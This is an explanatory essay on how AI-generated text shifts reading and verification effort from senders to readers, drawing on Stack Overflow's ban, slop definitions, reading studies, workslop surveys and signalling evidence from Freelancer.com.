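# Why AI-generated text can cost more to read than to produce, and what that does to the quality of online information

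## The claim and the costs it compares

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce a page of fluent prose in seconds, but people read no faster than before. Since late 2022, programmers, teachers and office workers have complained that this difference moves work from the people who send text to the people who receive it. Some also argue that it lowers the quality of the information people can find and trust online.

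The writer Dan Brooks gives a small example, in a passage that Alan Jacobs quotes on his blog, ayjay. A friend of Brooks tutors high-school students and sends their parents a weekly progress update. One parent replied with a 3,000-word email that had section headings and put the son's name in bold throughout. Brooks took these as signs of ChatGPT and estimated that the email took seconds to generate and minutes to read. He called it bad manners, somewhere between telling a pointless story about one's childhood and using a phone on speaker in an aeroplane. Brooks did not watch the parent write the email, so the generation time is his inference. The reading time is more certain, because 3,000 words take more than ten minutes at an ordinary pace and a tutor can hardly delete a client's email unread.

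### Three costs

Production cost is the time and money a sender spends to make one text. Reading cost is the time one reader spends reading a text and deciding what to do with it. Verification cost is the extra time and money needed to check whether the text is true. In the tutor's case, the production cost was perhaps a minute, and the reading cost was ten minutes or more, including the time to work out what the parent wanted. If the email had said that the school had changed its grading rules, calling the school to check would have been a verification cost. Verification often takes skill as well as time, and a reader who lacks the skill has to find or pay someone who has it.

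A text with many readers has always taken more time to read, in total, than to write. Suppose an essay takes ten hours to write and ten minutes to read. Sixty readers together spend as long on it as the writer did, and six thousand spend a hundred times as long. Few people would call that an imposition, because each reader gets the product of ten hours' work for ten minutes of reading. Total reading time exceeds production time once *N* is greater than *p*/*r*, where *N* is the number of readers, *p* is the production time and *r* is the reading time per person. For the essay, *p*/*r* is 60. LLMs introduce a new case, in which even a single reader spends more time on a text than the writer did. If an LLM brings *p* down to one minute, for example, *p*/*r* falls to one tenth.

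Whether the sender's shortcut wastes time overall is a separate question that depends on the number of readers, *N*. If AI saves the writer *S* minutes, and each reader needs *e* minutes more than a human-written version would have taken, the group loses time once *N* is greater than *S*/*e*. For example, if AI saves the writer an hour and adds six minutes per reader, the group loses time from the eleventh reader on. Bolkunov (2026), in *On AI writing*, makes this point about documents that circulate among colleagues, and estimates that he reads AI text at least a third more slowly than human text of the same length, before counting the models' verbosity. His estimate is a personal impression, but *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) lends it some support by finding that models overuse constructions that readers find hard to process. The calculation also assumes that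 the writer would otherwise have written the same thing without AI. The tutor's client might well have sent two lines instead, in which case the shortcut saved neither of them time.

### How the complaint developed

On 5 December 2022, five days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, moderators at Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, banned AI-generated posts. They called the ban temporary, but it was still in force in July 2026. According to Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026), ChatGPT's answers were often wrong but looked as if they might be good, and they were very easy to produce. Someone with expertise in the subject often had to read an answer in detail to establish that it was bad. Thousands of these AI-generated answers had "effectively swamped" the volunteers who maintained the site's quality. The moderators therefore sanctioned users instead of judging posts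 one at a time, even where a particular post would have been acceptable.

A user who replied the same day in the Stack Overflow thread wrote that an answer took a few seconds to create, but the person who asked then needed minutes to read and test it, as did every other reader who wanted to vote on it. Another user reported that accounts with only a handful of answers over several years were suddenly posting more than fifty in less than a day.

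Part of this case is outdated, because the error rate was for the 2022 version of ChatGPT. Later models answer programming questions far more reliably, so an unchecked answer is less risky for readers. Stack Overflow has since built its own AI answering tool, described in *AI for Developers, by Developers*, but users still may not paste AI answers into the site. In January 2023, one commenter had given a reason for treating the two differently: anyone who wants ChatGPT's answer can ask ChatGPT.

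Three years after the ban, the complaint had shifted from wrong answers to what a writer owes a reader. RFD 576, a "request for discussion" published by the computer maker Oxide, sets out how the company's staff should use LLMs. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) credits it to Bryan Cantrill. Its argument starts from the presumption that writing takes more work than reading. A reader who struggles with a passage can then assume that the writer understood it, and so has reason to keep trying. If a model generated the passage, the sender may barely have read it, and the reader may be looking for a meaning that isn't there. Oxide's staff are therefore generally not to write with LLMs. The paper allows more room for working documents, such as detailed responses to a customer's tender, where readers want correctness and care little who the author is. A human author must still verify the text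 and take responsibility for it.

Surfing Complexity's *I can't bear to read AI-generated prose* describes the same "implicit contract", under which a writer should always spend more time on a document than its reader does. The post then calls the feeling irrational, because people read non-fiction to learn something and in principle it should not matter where the words came from. Cantrill's argument suggests the feeling is less irrational, because where the words came from is evidence about whether anybody has thought them through, and a reader needs that evidence most when the text is difficult.

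By August 2026, a person who pastes AI output to colleagues had a nickname, "meat proxy", which Willison (2026) attributes to Niklas Gruhn. Willison also passed on the advice that the sender should read, understand and validate the output, then reply in their own words. In effect, the sender takes back some of the work of writing and checks the output once on behalf of every recipient.

### What counts as slop

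People usually call the material they complain about "slop", but definitions of the word differ in ways that matter here. After twenty specialists met at Columbia University in March 2026, Weedon, François and Ponak (2026) reported in *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* that the term had no agreed definition.

Dictionaries define slop by its quality. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, quote the Cambridge Dictionary's entry, "content on the internet that is of very low quality", especially when AI created it. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, found that quality is hard to judge consistently. They collected definitions from 19 experts in writing, linguistics, philosophy and related fields and drew up a list of faults, including inaccuracy, irrelevance, repetition, verbosity and low information density. Three professional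 copy-editors then judged a shared set of news articles and short answers. They agreed on whether a text was slop about as often as they would by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for full agreement, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11 between pairs of editors, though it was somewhat lower because they called few texts slop. In the news articles, the passages they highlighted as faulty overlapped by 64 to 80 per cent, so they saw similar defects but disagreed about when those defects made a text slop.

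In *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, Willison (2024) identifies slop by a lack of consent and care. He uses AI heavily himself but objects to people sharing its output unreviewed. On a page collecting his posts on the subject, he defines slop more briefly as AI-generated content that is both unrequested and unreviewed.

The definition of slop closest to the complaint comes from a Bluesky user whom Willison (2026) quoted in March: "something that takes more human effort to consume than it took to produce". Leon Furze builds on it in *The Effort Economy of Slop*, arguing that a writer who revises a sentence six times saves the reader work, while a sender who forwards raw output leaves that work to the reader. Furze applies the test whether or not AI is involved, and draws a comparison with flat-pack furniture, which the buyer assembles. He also distinguishes his point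 from that of *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026), which lists "asymmetric effort" among the typical features of slop. That paper compares the effort of making something with AI to the effort of making the same thing without it, and leaves the reader's effort out of the comparison.

An invented example shows how the definitions of slop differ. A manager asks whether a supplier's prices rose last year. An analyst spends two minutes prompting a model and forwards the twelve-page result without reading it. The report is correct throughout, but the answer is on page nine. Someone who equates quality with accuracy would not call it slop, while someone who uses the full list of faults from Shaib and colleagues would. Under Willison's definition, it is not slop because the manager asked for it, though it would be if the analyst had sent it to the whole department without being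 asked. Under the effort definition, it is clearly slop, because it took two minutes to produce and takes perhaps half an hour to read.

The other case is a careful text drafted with AI. An engineer gives a model her notes on a pump failure, spends three hours checking every figure and cutting the draft to two pages, and sends it to colleagues who read it in five minutes. The text is accurate and concise, she has reviewed it, and she spent far more time on it than any one reader, so it is not slop under any of the three definitions. The effort definition excludes it only if one compares her time with a single reader's. Forty colleagues reading for five minutes each would together spend more than three hours, and by that measure her text would be slop, as would every widely read book.

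The effort definition is the most useful of the three for stating the problem, but it is too broad because it leaves out the benefit to the reader. The Surfing Complexity blogger puts questions to LLMs all the time and reads the answers without resentment, although each takes seconds to generate and longer to read. A note that an expert writes in ten seconds may take a beginner an hour to understand and be worth the hour. This imbalance does harm when the text is not worth the time it takes to read and the reader can find this out only by reading it. Slop, in a sense that keeps what the definitions have in common, is AI-generated material that someone passes on with little care for whether it is worth the recipient's time.

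### Two older ideas

Concern about the cost of reading predates LLMs. In a 1971 essay on organisations in an information-rich world, the social scientist Herbert Simon observed that information consumes its recipients' attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He also argued that when information is plentiful, recipients bear most of its cost, and that the real cost of a newspaper includes the time it takes to read.

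Simon wrote about the effort of reading, whereas Brandolini's law is about verification. In 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini wrote on Twitter that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. The tenfold figure was a quip, not a measurement, and refuting a claim in public takes more effort than verifying it for oneself, because one must also persuade other people. Brandolini had in mind nonsense that a person still had to write. LLMs have reduced that effort too, and they extend the imbalance to text that contains no nonsense, since a correct but useless report takes as long to read as a correct and useful one.

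### The argument in steps

Put together, the complaints make an argument with four premises.

1. Production cost has fallen much further than reading cost and verification cost.
2. The effort visible in a text used to help readers choose what to read, and it no longer does.
3. Human attention is limited, so as the volume of text grows, people check a smaller share of it.
4. Unchecked text misleads some of the people who read it, or crowds out better text.

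Therefore the quality of information falls, unless something restores the balance.

In December 2022, Stack Overflow's moderators considered all four premises: AI-generated answers were easy to produce, they looked good, volunteers could not keep up with them, and users who came for correct answers risked getting wrong ones. The moderators banned these answers to try to restore the balance between the effort of producing answers and the effort of checking them. It is harder to tell whether the argument holds for the internet as a whole, and any one of the premises could be false even if the others are true.

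Premise 1 is about relative costs. *An Epidemic of Writing, a Famine of Reading* (Shah, 2026) states it most plainly: generative AI has made text close to free, and our capacity to read it "has not moved an inch". That is true of unaided readers, but people can also use LLMs to summarise and check text. If those uses become reliable enough, the other two costs will fall as well.

Premise 2 depends on a habit that Dwyer describes in *Slop is text you haven't read*. Readers used to skim a text and, if it was clear and organised, infer that someone had worked on it and that it therefore deserved their time. Economists would call the visible work a signal. The premise fails if other cues, such as the writer's name, serve readers equally well.

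Premise 3 is partly arithmetic. If volunteers can check 500 answers a day, they check 83 per cent when 600 arrive and 17 per cent when 3,000 arrive. This assumes that the same volunteers would have to check all 3,000. A filter that took little effort to run and screened answers before they reached the volunteers would change the result.

Premise 4 is the most contested step, because a smaller share of checked text does no damage by itself. If the additional text is as accurate as the old, readers are no more likely to be misled by an item they happen to open. Kommers and colleagues also dispute the crowding-out. They argue that people want more content than humans can supply, and that much of what any one person would like to read has too small an audience to be worth a human writer's time. AI text that serves such an audience doesn't displace anything. Crowding-out occurs only when the new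 text competes with better text for the same readers, as the pasted answers on Stack Overflow did.

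## What it takes to read, check and understand a text

Suppose a manager emails a 2,000-word report on a possible new supplier to 100 colleagues. Each of them glances at it to decide whether to read it in full (triage). Those who read on have to understand it (comprehension), and anyone who wants to act on it has to find out whether it is true (verification). Some will then have to answer the manager, ask for what is missing or redo the analysis (reply or repair). Triage and comprehension make up the reading cost, while verification and reply or repair are separate, additional costs. AI has affected these four tasks differently, so premise 1, that production cost has fallen much further than the costs on the reader's side, may not hold for all of them.

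### One report, 100 readers

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute. At the average speed, the report takes 8.4 minutes to read, so 100 colleagues spend 14 hours on it in total. Practice does not help much, because nobody can read faster than 1,000 words a minute without losing much of the meaning.

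Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a 2,000-word report is roughly 2,700 tokens. If a model produces 100 tokens a second and its owner charges $15 per million, the report takes 27 seconds and costs four cents. These figures are illustrative, since speeds and prices vary widely and some models reason at length before they answer. A model ten times slower and ten times more expensive would still finish in under five minutes for 40 cents. At $30 an hour, the time one colleague spends reading the report costs $4.20.

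Suppose the report cites ten sources. For each one, a reader might need a minute to check that it exists and another five to find the relevant passage and see whether it supports the claim. These times are guesses too, and a hard source could take an afternoon.

| Task | One person | All 100 colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the report | about half a minute | – |
| Reading it once | 8.4 minutes | 14 hours |
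| Checking that ten sources exist | 10 minutes | 17 hours |
| Checking that they support the claims | 50 minutes | 83 hours |

One colleague can check the ten citations in an hour and tell the rest, or the manager can check them before sending the report, so 100 people don't have to spend 100 hours on the same task. Comprehension is harder to share. A good summary would spare most colleagues most of the 14 hours, but anyone who needs to understand the report in full has to read it.

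### Triage

A reader can often dismiss a text in seconds, and AI has not made this any faster for people who read unaided. They may now also have to decide whether a person or a machine wrote the text. In *Turing Fatigue*, the psychologist Jamil Zaki describes a meter in his head that swings between "robot" and "human" whenever he opens an email or an essay. Stock phrases push it toward "robot" and typos toward "human", though writers have learned to add typos on purpose. Zaki suspects that this constant judging tires people, but he knows of no study that has measured the effect.

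A label disclosing the use of AI can itself take up readers' attention. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, tracked the eyes of 34 people as they read short news articles that ChatGPT had edited or partly written. With a one-line notice about the use of AI, readers' eyes rested longer on the page and jumped about more. A detailed notice had no such effect, although it was longer. The researchers suggest that the short notice raised a question without answering it. Readers' own ratings of their effort did not change, so the burden was slight. Everyone also read the unlabelled articles first, so the comparison between labelled and unlabelled articles is less reliable than the one between the two notices.

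### Comprehension

Bolkunov's impression was that AI text takes him at least a third longer to read than human text of the same length. A Danish experiment suggests the opposite. *Reading the reader's mind through eye tracking* (Ilyas, Noor and colleagues, 2025) compared how people read human-written and AI-generated passages. Brown (2025) interviewed the team and describes the set-up in *Do not assume that text generated by artificial intelligence is interchangeable with human writing*. Microsoft's Copilot imitated Hans Christian Andersen, Karen Blixen and Søren Kierkegaard, and twelve adults each read six short texts, some by these writers and some by Copilot. The readers' eyes paused more briefly on the imitations, which usually means that a text takes less effort to read. The imitations also had shorter sentences and fewer long words.

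This result is uncertain. Readers' pupils were wider for the imitations of Andersen and Blixen, which could reflect more effort or more interest. Prajod and colleagues cite the same experiment for the opposite main result, longer pauses on the AI text. Brown's account is probably more reliable, because Brown spoke to the researchers. The number of readers is also uncertain, since the paper's abstract gives 13. A passage that is easier to read than Kierkegaard may still be harder than an ordinary office email.

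For *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on existing eye-tracking records to predict how long people look at each word. Instead of testing new readers, they applied the model to 496 news articles and to rewrites of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model. The predicted reading time was 117.1 seconds for the average original and 115.6 for the average rewrite. The rewrites were about 3 per cent shorter, but the predicted time per word was slightly higher, at 233.4 milliseconds against 229.9. Longer and rarer words increased the time per word, while more predictable phrasing partly offset the increase.

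The gap of 3.5 milliseconds is much smaller than the model's typical error of 15 or 16 milliseconds a word on texts it had not seen, so the result depends on those errors averaging out over many articles. The model was also trained only on data from people reading human prose, so it could miss a difficulty specific to AI prose. Still, there is no evidence here of a difference anywhere near a third.

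The prompt in that experiment told GPT-5.6 Terra to cover the same facts and add nothing. People sending text in ordinary life don't have that restriction, and length affects reading time far more than speed per word does. If the manager's own version of the supplier report had been 300 words long, each colleague would have needed 1.25 minutes to read it instead of 8.4. Gureckis describes this happening in good scientific work in *The cost of AI Over-Gloss*. Authors used to ask whether one more table was worth the effort. Now a table takes seconds to make, so they include it, and the reader gets a thorough paper with a 60-page appendix.

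Extra material can add to a reader's effort even when it improves the reader's work. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), people prepared a professional case, some with the case file alone and others with AI help. The AI help improved their preparation, but no version of it made the task feel easier than working from the file alone. Those who received a complete AI analysis at the start reported the most effort, since they had to read the analysis as well as the file.

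### Does fluent prose hide mistakes?

Stack Overflow's moderators worried about answers that looked good but were wrong. The software researcher Monperrus makes the same complaint about programs, saying that plausible code is harder to review than code with obvious faults. The reason may be that smooth prose gives readers fewer occasions to stop, whereas a clumsy sentence makes them pause, and they may then notice that the claim is false.

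The evidence for this is indirect. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) tested people on understanding computer code. With AI help the task felt easier, but their measured workload rose by 11.2 per cent. A feeling of ease is therefore a poor guide to how hard someone is working, and perhaps also to how well they have understood. But the experiment tested people working on code with an AI assistant, not whether readers notice errors in prose. A direct test would plant the same errors in a smooth and a rough version of one text and count how many readers found in each.

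### Verification

Some checks now cost almost nothing. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), a comparison of tools that look for fabricated references, simple rule-based software can check a reference for a fraction of a cent. An LLM costs a few cents, and one that works through several steps costs two to five times as much. Checking whether a source supports a claim takes more work, but software can attempt that too. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes a program that checked scientific manuscripts with a median of 39 references in a median of 11 minutes each, most of it spent fetching the cited papers. At the same rate, the ten citations in the supplier report would take under three minutes, compared with the hour assumed for a person.

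Automated checking still needs a person, however. In one test of RefVerifier, the program rated 25 of 118 claims "partially supported" where a human judge had rated them "supported", and somebody has to recheck those. When fakes are rare, false positives, meaning real references wrongly flagged as fake, can also make up much of what a tool returns. If 20 of 1,000 references are fabricated, a tool that catches all 20 but also flags 5 per cent of the genuine ones will return 69 references, 49 of them genuine. *HALLMARK* concludes that LLM checks are worthwhile mainly where fakes are common or where people review the flagged entries afterwards.

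Text written to deceive is harder to check. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven leading models produce 5,880 false or misleading news articles, and used an AI agent with web search to fact-check them. Checking the articles cost 3 to 169 times as much as producing them, so the imbalance in premise 1 exists even without a human reader. Some articles attributed claims to real institutions, and the agent could not settle those without an expert or non-public information. The ratios do not carry over to office documents, because an honest report with links to its sources would be much cheaper to check.

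Senders may take longer to check a text before passing it on if AI wrote it. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) found that people who had handed a writing task to an ordinary chatbot later took longer to evaluate AI-generated content. It tentatively suggests that they had learned less about the subject while the chatbot wrote, and had to catch up when they evaluated the content.

### When a machine can certify the answer

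Monperrus argues that machines should do all the checking of AI output because people can never keep pace with it. Mathematics comes closest to showing how that would work. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes a proof so that every step follows from stated rules, and a program checks each step. The program applies the same checks whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, and it is as reliable on long proofs as on short ones. People still have to confirm that the formal statement says what the theorem is supposed to say, but that statement is usually a small part of the text. Checking a proof in this form now takes people little effort, as does producing one with AI.

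Outside such systems, checking can still take up much of the time that AI saves. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes how researchers used GPT-5.4 Pro to settle a question about AdaBoost, a machine-learning method. The final result was correct and certified, but verification alone took 21 prompts and twelve and a half hours of waiting for the model. Asking models to criticise the proposed solution removed some false claims but not every error. The researchers' own effort moved from finding arguments to checking them, which they describe as a lot of work that needs its own expertise.

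Besides certainty that a theorem is true, mathematicians want a proof to show them why it is true and which of the proof's ideas will work elsewhere. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI can now solve major problems, but called solving them a proxy for the real goal, understanding. Harris (2026), co-author of a declaration on the subject, had said much the same in June in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*. Lean's verdict doesn't provide this understanding. To understand a certified proof, a mathematician still has to work through it, and may find it harder to follow than a proof that a person wrote for other people to read.

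How hard a proof is to understand depends partly on what the author does after finding it. Saunders (2026), in *Anyone Can Make Knowledge Now, but Who Can Answer for It?*, reports a toy model by the mathematician Terence Tao. In the model, an author used to need six months to solve a hard problem and one more to explain the solution properly. After six months of work, most authors were willing to spend the extra month, so 90 of 100 solutions came with a careful explanation. If AI cuts the solving to a day but the writing only to three weeks, Tao's invented figures become 5,000 solutions and 500 careful explanations. Readers then have over five times as many good papers, but nine papers in ten are poorly written. In this model AI has made a result quick to find, and Lean could make it easy to certify, but a good explanation still takes weeks.

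Few texts can be checked the way proofs can. Saunders observes that verification has become easier mainly where a machine can test a claim against something definite. A program can confirm that a supplier's prices add up or that a cited article exists, but it has much less information with which to check a report's claim that the supplier is reliable.

### Reply and repair

The main figures on this task come from a survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers, which the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab carried out in August and September 2025. The researchers coined the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks polished but lacks substance. About 40 per cent of the workers said they had received some in the past month, according to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025). They estimated that each instance took 1 hour 56 minutes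 to deal with, and 18 per cent admitted to sending it themselves. BetterUp has an interest in these numbers. Its infographic on the survey presents workslop as a failure of leadership and advertises the company's own platform as the remedy.

AB magazine's *Stop the workslop* reports that recipients spent only about 20 minutes more than they would have if the sender had not used AI, a comparison that most retellings leave out. On that estimate, five-sixths of the two hours would have gone on the colleague's work anyway, so the two-hour figure overstates the time lost to AI. The article also puts the loss at $186 per employee per month, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the 40 per cent or so who received workslop, and the total appears to count the full two hours. Counting only the additional 20 minutes would reduce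 it to roughly $1.6 million.

Recipients guessed all of these times, and the 20 minutes is a guess about something that did not happen. If that figure is roughly right, a sender who saves an hour by using AI wastes time overall only if the text goes to four or more people. Sending workslop to one colleague would then be rude but would still save time overall.

A newer survey found that the complaint persists, but did not measure the time involved. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees. Of those who answered one of the questions, 18.9 per cent said that AI shifted work from senders to recipients. AI can also help recipients by shortening a bloated report or drafting an answer, but a drafted answer gives the original sender another text to read.

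### How far premise 1 holds

Producing text with AI takes longer than the half-minute in the example if the sender takes care. Several surveys since 2025 have asked workers how much time they spend on the AI output they use. ITPro's *Workers are wasting half a day each week fixing AI ‘workslop’* reports that workers surveyed by the software company Zapier spent an average of four and a half hours a week revising, correcting or redoing it, although 92 per cent of them said that AI made them more productive. Glean, another software company, found 6.4 hours, according to People Matters, but included the time people spend giving AI tools the background they need. Workday estimated that rework cancels about 37 per cent of the time AI saves, according to Accounting Today's *37% of AI time savings eroded by need to review and revise*. All three companies sell workplace software and relied on workers'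 own estimates. Even with the loss Workday estimated, workers keep about 63 per cent of the time saved, so careful senders still produce text faster than before. Only those who pass the output on unchecked can produce it in a few seconds for a few cents.

With that limit, premise 1 is best supported for comprehension. People read no faster than they used to, AI prose takes about as long to read per word as other prose, and senders can now add words without effort. Triage doesn't take unaided readers any less effort either, but it takes so little time per item that this matters only when there are many items. For verification, the premise holds where a check needs judgement, an expert or information that is not public, but not for formal proofs or for checking that a citation exists. There is little evidence on repair, and the only available estimate is that AI adds 20 minutes.

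## Effort as a sign of worth

According to premise 2, readers could once choose what to read partly by how much effort a text showed, and AI has made that guide unreliable. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained how such a guide can work, using education as his example. Employers cannot see ability directly, but if studying is easier for able people, a degree can identify them even when the course taught them nothing useful. The degree is informative in this way if earning it is worthwhile for the people an employer wants but not for others. The same condition applies to the work visible in a text, its effort signal.

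### When a letter is informative

Suppose a tailored job letter improves an applicant's chance of an interview, and any applicant would consider that worth 2 units of effort. Writing the letter takes a keen applicant 1 unit, because she already knows the firm, and an indifferent applicant 3. The keen applicant gains 1 by writing and the indifferent one would lose 1, so only keen applicants write. If 20 of 100 applicants are keen, the employer receives 20 letters.

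AI then cuts the effort of writing a letter to 0.05 for keen and less keen applicants alike. Everybody now gains 1.95 by writing, so the employer receives 100 letters, 20 of them from keen applicants. That is the same share as among all applicants, so the employer learns nothing from a letter. Employers who notice this will reward letters less, but applicants will keep writing as long as a letter is worth more than 0.05 to them. If 99 applicants send letters, the employer may also reject the one who didn't.

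Making writing easier does not always spoil the signal. If AI cut the effort required to 0.5 for keen applicants and 2.5 for indifferent ones, only the keen would write, as before, and they would save half their effort. Even when AI narrows the gap between the two groups, the keen may still stand out by doing more. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) shows that easier imitation can raise the standard that able applicants have to meet, sometimes by so much that they put more effort into signalling than they did without AI.

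A simplified version of his model shows how. Letters can now be any length, and a page takes a keen applicant 1 unit of effort and an indifferent one 3. Two-thirds of a page is enough to deter indifferent applicants, because writing it would take them 2 units, as much as the benefit is worth. Keen applicants spend 0.67 units on it. If AI lowers the effort per page to 0.1 for keen applicants and 0.2 for indifferent ones, keen applicants have to write ten pages to deter the others, which takes 1 unit in total. They work harder than before although each page takes them a tenth of the effort, and the employer has ten pages to read instead of less than one.

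### Job proposals on Freelancer.com

The best evidence on premise 2 comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. In April 2023, the site gave subscribers to its more expensive plans a button that wrote a tailored proposal. Employers could not see who had used it.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each one responded to the job, and marked down proposals copied from a worker's earlier application. They measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job and the application. Before ChatGPT, this averaged only a minute and a half, but when the same worker spent longer, the proposal scored higher.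 Workers with higher-scoring proposals were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers valued these proposals enough that a score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250.

By spring 2024 that figure had fallen to $15, and the score no longer predicted a five-star result. Proposals from the site's AI tool averaged 11.9 points, against 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, and the AI-written proposals that took longer scored lower. The time a worker spent still predicted a good result, but employers couldn't see that time directly and could no longer infer it from the proposal.

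Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the months around the tool's launch, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs. They measured tailoring by how closely the important words in a proposal matched those in the job description. They compared workers with and without access to the tool and found that using it raised tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations. Workers who had written the most generic proposals improved the most. Workers submitted over three-quarters of the AI proposals within a minute of clicking on the tool.

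After the site launched its AI tool, the link between tailoring and callbacks, meaning private messages from an employer to an applicant, weakened by 52 per cent. The link with job offers disappeared. For callbacks, the link weakened by 70 per cent for AI-assisted proposals and by 36 per cent for proposals from workers who did not use the tool, though some of these workers may have used ChatGPT instead. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 five weeks before the launch, so the site's tool may not have caused the whole decline.

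It is less clear whether the tool helped the people who had it. Access raised their chance of a callback by 5.2 per cent, but Cui and colleagues call this result suggestive because it assumes that the two groups of workers would otherwise have followed the same trend. Two field experiments on cover letters in *Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad and colleagues, 2026) found no increase in interviews from using AI. AI improved the weaker applicants' letters most, but mainly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves.

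Some effort still seems to improve a worker's chances. Among AI-assisted proposals on Freelancer.com, an extra three minutes of editing was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of an offer, compared with an average chance of 0.44 per cent. The comparison is between each worker's own proposals, so the difference does not simply reflect better workers editing more. But workers may spend longer on proposals for the jobs that suit them best, where they would have a better chance anyway.

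### Who gains when the signal disappears

To estimate the effect of losing the signal by itself, Galdin and Silbert modelled the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated it with proposals that gave employers no information. Employers then had to rely on price and other visible details, such as a worker's reputation and country. They hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Hiring fell most, by 24 per cent, for able workers with high costs, because they could not compete on price.

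The market as a whole lost only about 1 per cent of its value. Wages fell by 5 per cent, and workers as a group were 4 per cent worse off even though they no longer spent time on proposals. Employers were slightly better off, because lower wages more than made up for weaker hires. These figures come from a simulation in which proposals became completely uninformative, whereas in 2024 employers still gave them some weight.

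Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the shares of jobs filled and completed in the months after the tool's launch. These figures cover the whole market, so they might not reveal a shift from better workers to worse ones, which is the main effect in the simulation. Premise 2 therefore holds on Freelancer.com in that employers lost a useful guide, but the measured harm fell mostly on able workers rather than on the employers who had to read the proposals.

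### Complex prose in scientific papers

Freelance proposals are short, and employers soon learn whether the work was any good. Scientific papers take months to write and hours to assess, so a reviewer has more reason to look for shortcuts. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested one such shortcut, judging a paper by the complexity of its prose. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024, and used word patterns in the abstracts to estimate which ones AI had helped to write. They measured complexity by the length of sentences and words, and quality by whether a journal or conference had published the paper by June 2024.

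More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI use, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers, which were more complex on average. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal, so the result does not depend on using publication as the measure of quality.

This result shows that complex prose has become a worse guide to the quality of research, but it doesn't show that AI made the research worse. Kusumegi and colleagues note that their method almost certainly misses authors who edit AI text heavily. The papers it detects may therefore come disproportionately from authors who took less care with everything, including the research. Complexity is also only a rough measure of polish, because a good editor often shortens sentences. The data end in mid-2024, before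 the release of the models that now do some of the research as well as the writing.

### Fifty kinds of effort

In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, lists 50 kinds of communication that the effort of writing once limited. Besides job proposals and papers, they include letters to politicians, grant proposals, recommendation letters, insurance claims, freedom-of-information requests, dating-app messages and reports to whistleblower lines. Narayanan grades the evidence for each, from named institutions with checkable numbers down to thin or second-hand reports, and marks claims that are unverified or come from interested parties. According to one entry, a Californian cybersecurity firm cut the time to draft a sales email from 15 minutes to 45 seconds.

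The catalogue quotes the economist Judd Kessler, who writes that a tailored cover letter "became a prerequisite rather than a differentiator", as in the example where everyone writes. It also reports that AI raised callbacks by 51 per cent, a figure from an earlier version of the study by Cui and colleagues. The November 2026 version puts the effect of using the tool at about 44 per cent, and treats that estimate as being as tentative as the 5.2 per cent for access.

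Across these 50 cases, effort could convey information or limit the number of submissions, and Spence's model describes only the first effect. An hour spent on a recommendation letter is informative because few people would give an hour to someone they thought poorly of. The work of filling in an insurance claim is little evidence of whether the claim is valid, but it keeps down the number of claims. AI removes both the information and the limit. The catalogue is good evidence that writing now takes less effort in many places, but the Freelancer.com studies are unusual in measuring whether that effort had been informative.

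### Was effort a fair filter?

Spence's model sorts people by how hard an act is for them, which can depend on much besides keenness or ability. An application letter in English takes longer for someone who has dyslexia or learned the language as an adult, and it is harder to fit in for someone with two jobs or a small child. Richer applicants could always pay somebody to help. Employers could not tell whom this filter kept out, because they never saw the applications those people didn't send. On this view, AI gives everyone the help that only some could afford, and readers have lost a guide they trusted too much.

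The job-letter example can include this objection. Suppose five of the 20 keen applicants write in a second language, so a letter takes them 3 units of effort, while five of the 80 indifferent applicants are quick, fluent writers who need only 1. Before AI, the employer receives 20 letters, 15 from keen applicants and five from indifferent ones, but none from the keen second-language writers. After AI, all 100 write. If the employer still has time for only 20 letters and picks them at random, she will on average read four from keen applicants, one of them a second-language writer. The keen second-language writers' chance of being read has risen from zero to one in five, while the other keen applicants' chance has fallen from certainty to one in five. The filter was unfair, but without it the employer still has far fewer keen applicants to choose from.

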